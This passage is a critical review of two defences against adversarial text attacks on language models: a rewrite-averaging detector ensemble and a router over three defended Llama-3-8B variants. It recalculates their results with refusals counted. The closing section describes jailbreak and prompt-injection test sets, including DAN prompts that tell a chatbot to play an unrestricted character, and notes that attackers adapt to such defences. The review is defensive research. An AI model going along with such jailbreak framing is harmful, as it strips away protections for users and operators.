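| BERT with adversarial training | 50.64% | 48.70% | 39.67% | 63.41% |
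| BERT with a language model that cleans the text | 19.42% | 20.98% | 19.80% | 34.54% |
| BERT with averaged rewrites | 16.02% | 16.36% | 23.34% | 31.91% |
| Five detectors with averaged rewrites | 12.08% | 15.22% | 14.95% | 19.68% |

The rewrites provided most of the protection against character and word edits. Adding four more detectors hardly changed the success rate of the word-level attack but cut the sentence-level attack's from 23.34% to 14.95%. The rewrites and the added detectors therefore complement each other, which is the best reason to combine them. However, cleaning the text with a language model already gave much of the benefit, and it worked better than averaged rewrites against TREPAT when both used only BERT.

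The complete system also gives less weight to rewrites on which the detectors disagree and to detectors whose outputs vary between rewrites. A small network then adjusts these weights. Training alternates between the detectors and this network, using separate data for each because detectors look more reliable than they are on texts they were trained on.

In a second experiment, Chai and colleagues trained the complete system on the first three attacks and tested it on ExplainDrive, which succeeded 13.16% of the time. ExplainDrive succeeded 15.38% of the time against the best rival, a form of adversarial training called MRAT, after the researchers had also given MRAT five detectors and several variants of each text. In the first experiment, when MRAT used only BERT, the attack's success rate was 72.95%. Combining models and text variants therefore seems to matter much more than the special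 weighting.

The size of this improvement is uncertain because the two experiments used different training data. The researchers also describe testing every system on the same set of ExplainDrive texts, although they assume elsewhere that the attacker knows the detector. If they prepared these texts in advance, the second experiment does not show how well the ensembles would resist a direct search.

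Chai and colleagues' argument against ordinary ensembles also probably contains an error. They cite Jin and colleagues as finding that texts made to fool a convolutional network also fooled a recurrent network 84.9% of the time and BERT 90.2% of the time. These numbers look like accuracies rather than success rates, because Jin and colleagues found that most reviews that fooled a recurrent network did not fool BERT. Adversarial texts transfer less easily than Chai and colleagues suggest, so results on texts prepared for other models are even less informative about an ensemble.

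The system takes a lot of compute to run. With nine rewrites, the language model has to write nine texts and the detectors have to make 50 classifications for each incoming post.

### A router for three defences

In June 2026, Abouzaid and colleagues published a hybrid defence that uses three versions of Llama-3-8B, each defended in a different way. The entropy-based version refuses to answer when the model spreads its probability over too many possible next tokens. The uncertainty-based version is trained to mark its answers as sure or unsure. The geometric version removes the dominant direction from the text's internal vectors, as PURE does, and always answers.

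A small network decides how to use them for each input, based on 31 numerical features:

- six describe the text, such as its length, the variety of its words and its share of capital letters;
- six concern entropy, including its distance from the refusal threshold;
- seven concern the model's stated certainty and its confidence in the answer;
- five indicate the source of the input (one of the four main datasets or "other");
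- four compare the defences, for instance by recording whether they agree;
- three measure how much the geometric defence changed the text's vectors.

Abouzaid and colleagues built two versions of a system that uses three defences. The router selects one defence for each input, while the weighted version blends the outputs of all three. The router does not save much computation, because it has to run more than one defence before it can compare them.

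The system was tested on four datasets. FEVER contains factual claims to check against evidence, HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from more than one document, and CSQA and SIQA contain commonsense questions.

### Where the undefended model fails

The undefended Llama model had a clean accuracy of only 51.76% on FEVER. The researchers attacked it with character edits and with versions of TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS. They define the attack success rate as the share of attacked inputs that lead to a wrong answer. This includes inputs the model may have got wrong without an attack, so the third column of the table estimates how much of the original accuracy each attack removed. The last column shows the average increase in entropy under each attack.

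| Attack | Success rate | Loss relative to clean accuracy | Rise in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 64.96% | 32% | 0.55 |
| PWWS | 79.63% | 61% | 0.48 |
| Character edits | 88.28% | 77% | 0.12 |
| TextBugger | 97.64% | 95% | 0.30 |

The two most damaging attacks raised entropy least. An entropy threshold is therefore least likely to flag the edits that cause most of the errors, which is a good reason to add another kind of defence. The results for the defended systems pool all the attacks, so they do not show whether the hybrid fixes this weakness.

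The geometric defence was the strongest single defence under attack on all four datasets. On FEVER, it answered 76.25% of attacked inputs correctly, compared with 24.46% for the undefended model and 67.29% for FreeLB. On CSQA, FreeLB scored 22.11%, less than half the undefended model's 48.03%.

The geometric defence also raised clean accuracy on FEVER from 51.76% to 81.65%. PURE usually lowered clean accuracy slightly, so removing one direction can hardly explain a gain of about 30 points. The gain more likely came from a difference in how the models learned the task. If so, comparisons with the undefended model overstate what the defences contribute.

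### Clean results, counting refusals

Abouzaid and colleagues calculate accuracy only on inputs the system answers. By this measure, the router scored highest on all four datasets. On FEVER, it refused 14.11% of unmodified claims and was right on 95.10% of the rest, so it answered 81.7% of all claims correctly (0.8589 × 95.10%).

| Dataset | Router, accuracy on answered inputs | Router, refusal rate | Router, correct out of all | Geometric defence, correct out of all |
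|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 95.10% | 14.11% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| HotpotQA | 88.02% | 22.15% | 68.5% | 79.3% |
| CSQA | 89.35% | 0.08% | 89.3% | 78.6% |
| SIQA | 91.61% | 0.31% | 91.3% | 80.0% |

On FEVER, the router gave as many correct answers as the geometric defence but far fewer wrong ones (4% of all inputs instead of 18%). Its advantage was larger on the commonsense questions, where it gave about 11 percentage points more correct answers and hardly ever refused. On HotpotQA, it refused more than a fifth of the questions and answered fewer correctly than the geometric defence.

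These clean results are the strongest evidence for the hybrid. For comparison, Abouzaid and colleagues mention LLM-Wiki, a 2026 question-answering system without adversarial defences, which reached an F1 of 83.9 on the whole HotpotQA test set. The router's F1 was 80.68, counting only the questions it answered.

### Results under attack

Under attack, the router's accuracy on answered inputs was again the highest, between 79.85% and 94.06%. But it refused most inputs:

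| Dataset | Router, refusal rate | Router, correct / wrong | Geometric defence, correct / wrong | Undefended, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 81.11% | 16.9% / 2.0% | 76.3% / 23.8% | 24.5% |
| HotpotQA | 89.96% | 8.0% / 2.0% | 76.3% / 23.7% | 51.0% |
| CSQA | 86.47% | 11.8% / 1.7% | 70.5% / 29.5% | 48.0% |
| SIQA | 96.81% | 3.0% / 0.2% | 75.5% / 24.5% | 40.6% |

The last three columns give shares of all attacked inputs. The router answered fewer inputs correctly than the undefended model on every dataset. On SIQA, the geometric defence gave 25 times as many correct answers. The weighted version performed similarly, answering between 2% and 23% of all inputs correctly.

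The gains that Abouzaid and colleagues highlight give a different impression because they exclude refusals and are measured against the undefended model. The largest gains in accuracy, both on FEVER, are 43.34 points on clean data and 64.92 under attack. The gains over the geometric defence are 13.45 and 13.13 points. When refused inputs are counted too, the gain on clean data disappears and the router is 59 points behind under attack.

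Whether the router is still the better choice depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If a correct answer is worth 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −c, then on attacked FEVER claims the router scores 16.9 − 2.0c points per 100 inputs and the geometric defence 76.3 − 23.8c. The router therefore does better when c is above about 2.7. The threshold is 3.1 for HotpotQA, 2.1 for CSQA and 3.0 for SIQA. These thresholds apply only when all inputs are attacked.

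Refusing may therefore be right when a person can take over, as in a newsroom where an editor can check a doubtful claim. It is also right when the attacker wants the system to do something harmful, since no useful answer is lost.

If a social network publishes every post that its checker declines to judge, an attacker only has to trigger a refusal. High refusal rates can also affect users who are not attacking anything. One example of a TextBugger edit replaces "colour" with "color", which is the American spelling.

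### Information a deployed system would not have

The router's refusals separate attacked inputs from clean ones very well on the commonsense datasets. On SIQA, the router refused 96.81% of attacked questions and 0.31% of clean ones. RTD-Guard detected a similar share of attacked news stories, but with a false-alarm rate of 10%.

One of the 31 features may explain part of this. Abouzaid and colleagues call it the "semantic shift between original and perturbed inputs", so it compares the text with the version from before the attack. The difference would presumably be zero for a clean text, so the router could detect altered text from this feature alone. A deployed system receives only the altered version, so it cannot calculate this value. Rerunning the tests without the feature would show how much the router depends on it.

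A smaller problem is that some features identify the dataset, which lets the router learn, for instance, that one defence works best on SIQA. A company that uses the system for a single task could supply these features, but a general assistant would first have to work out what kind of question it had received.

### Figures that do not fit together

Several of the success rates that Abouzaid and colleagues report conflict with their definition. The undefended model was right on 48.03% of attacked CSQA questions, so if it answered all of them, it was wrong on 51.97%. But the reported success rate is 63.12%. Accuracy and success rate therefore add up to more than 111% here, and to more than 109% for the geometric defence on FEVER. A measure that counted only inputs the model originally got right could produce such sums, but the paper does not define success rate that way.

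For some systems that can refuse, the success rate is instead exactly 100% minus the refusal rate. The weighted version, for example, refused 70.09% of attacked FEVER claims and has a success rate of 29.91%. This counts every answer as a successful attack, including correct ones. The router's 10.00% on HotpotQA is almost certainly too high for the same reason. It answered only 10.04% of the questions and got about four-fifths of those right, so its success rate by the stated definition should be about 2%. The error makes the router look worse at avoiding wrong answers than it is.

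The refusal rates are also hard to reconcile. On attacked HotpotQA questions, the entropy-based defence refused 47.38% and the uncertainty-based one 22.48%, while the geometric defence never refuses. Even if the first two never refused the same question, together they would have refused only 69.86%. A router that passed each question to one of the three could refuse at most that share, but the reported rate is 89.96%. Either the router also refuses questions on some other basis, or the figures come from different tests. The same problem arises on CSQA.

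On HotpotQA, the undefended model also scored higher on attacked questions (50.99%) than on clean ones (44.00%), which is unexpected because the attacks are designed to cause errors. The refusal rates of the entropy-based and uncertainty-based defences on clean data are still marked "TBC", so their shares of correct answers cannot be compared with the router's. Until the researchers explain these discrepancies, the recalculated figures are best treated as approximate. Small corrections would not change the finding that the router refuses most attacked inputs.

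### Questions from unfamiliar fields

Abouzaid and colleagues also trained the system on all four datasets together and tested it on two others. AeroEngQA has 80 questions about aerospace engineering, and CPIQA has 2,364 about climate science. On clean questions, the router's accuracy was 92.50% on AeroEngQA and 91.37% on CPIQA, compared with 49.00% and 45.00% for the undefended model, but the refusal rates are again missing.

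The refusal rates under attack are available, so the following table gives the share of all attacked questions answered correctly:

| Dataset | Undefended | FreeLB | Weighted version | Router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AeroEngQA | 45.0% | 45.5% | 35.7% | 32.3% |
| CPIQA | 27.0% | 34.2% | 33.1% | 17.6% |

Both versions of the hybrid gave fewer correct answers than FreeLB, though the weighted version came close on CPIQA. The router also gave few wrong answers, about 6% on AeroEngQA and 3% on CPIQA. It refused less often than on the familiar datasets, at 62.00% on AeroEngQA and 79.11% on CPIQA. The comparison does not include the geometric defence alone, so it cannot show whether the other two components help with unfamiliar subjects.

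The undefended model lost only four points of accuracy on AeroEngQA but 18 on CPIQA. Abouzaid and colleagues suggest that technical vocabulary leaves an attacker fewer synonyms to choose from. This is plausible, but with 80 questions, a four-point drop is only about three answers.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

The last tests use attacks that the hybrid did not encounter in training. SafeGuard contains 10,296 prompts, some of which attempt prompt injection. AdvBench contains 520 harmful requests, and DAN contains 1,405 jailbreak prompts, many of which tell a chatbot to play a character without restrictions. The two baselines are ProtectAI v1, a DeBERTa classifier trained to detect prompt injection, and NeMoGuard, a jailbreak detector. The table shows reported refusal rates:

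| System | SafeGuard | AdvBench | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v1 | 40.79% | 0.58% | 73.67% |
| NeMoGuard | 21.27% | 85.58% | 96.44% |
| Weighted version | 91.79% | 97.50% | 77.72% |
| Router | 90.38% | 97.31% | 85.69% |

Here a refusal is usually the right response to an attack, and the attack success rates are 100% minus these figures. Neither baseline did well on all three datasets, whereas the router refused at least 85% of attacks on each. NeMoGuard was clearly better on DAN, possibly because its training data contained similar prompts. ProtectAI's failure on AdvBench is weak evidence about its quality, because a direct request for harmful information contains no injected command to detect.

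NeMoGuard's result on SafeGuard is probably wrong. Abouzaid and colleagues describe the detector as having high recall and low precision, which does not match a refusal rate of 21.27%. With recall that low, the F1 score could not exceed 35%, even with perfect precision, but they report 47.62%. The refusal and success rates may be swapped. In that case, NeMoGuard caught 78.73% of the attacks, and the router's lead is about 12 points instead of 69.

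Abouzaid and colleagues do not report how often the systems refuse harmless prompts for AdvBench or DAN. SafeGuard does contain harmless prompts, and its figures allow a rough estimate if accuracy means the share of all prompts that a system sorts correctly. ProtectAI's results then imply that about 30% of the prompts are attacks. With that proportion, the router's accuracy of 82.65% implies that it refused about a fifth of harmless prompts, and the weighted version's 58.16% implies that it refused more than half.

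This also affects the highlighted reduction in attack success of up to 51 points compared with existing detectors. The 51-point figure is the difference between ProtectAI and the weighted version on SafeGuard. By the estimate above, the weighted version achieves this reduction by turning away most legitimate users.

The researchers also set a different threshold for each dataset: 4.60 for SafeGuard, 2.50 for AdvBench and 0.6709 for DAN. If these are entropy values in nats, they correspond to a choice among about 99, 12 and 2 equally likely tokens. A deployed system would need one threshold for all attacks, because the kind of attack is not known in advance. Testing the hybrid with a single threshold, on a mixture of attacks and ordinary requests, would show more fairly how it handles new threats.

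None of the experiments used an attack designed against the complete hybrid. Abouzaid and colleagues leave such a test to future work and acknowledge that an attacker could target both the individual defences and the network that chooses between them. Defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks have often performed well on existing prompts and then failed against attackers who adapted to the defences.
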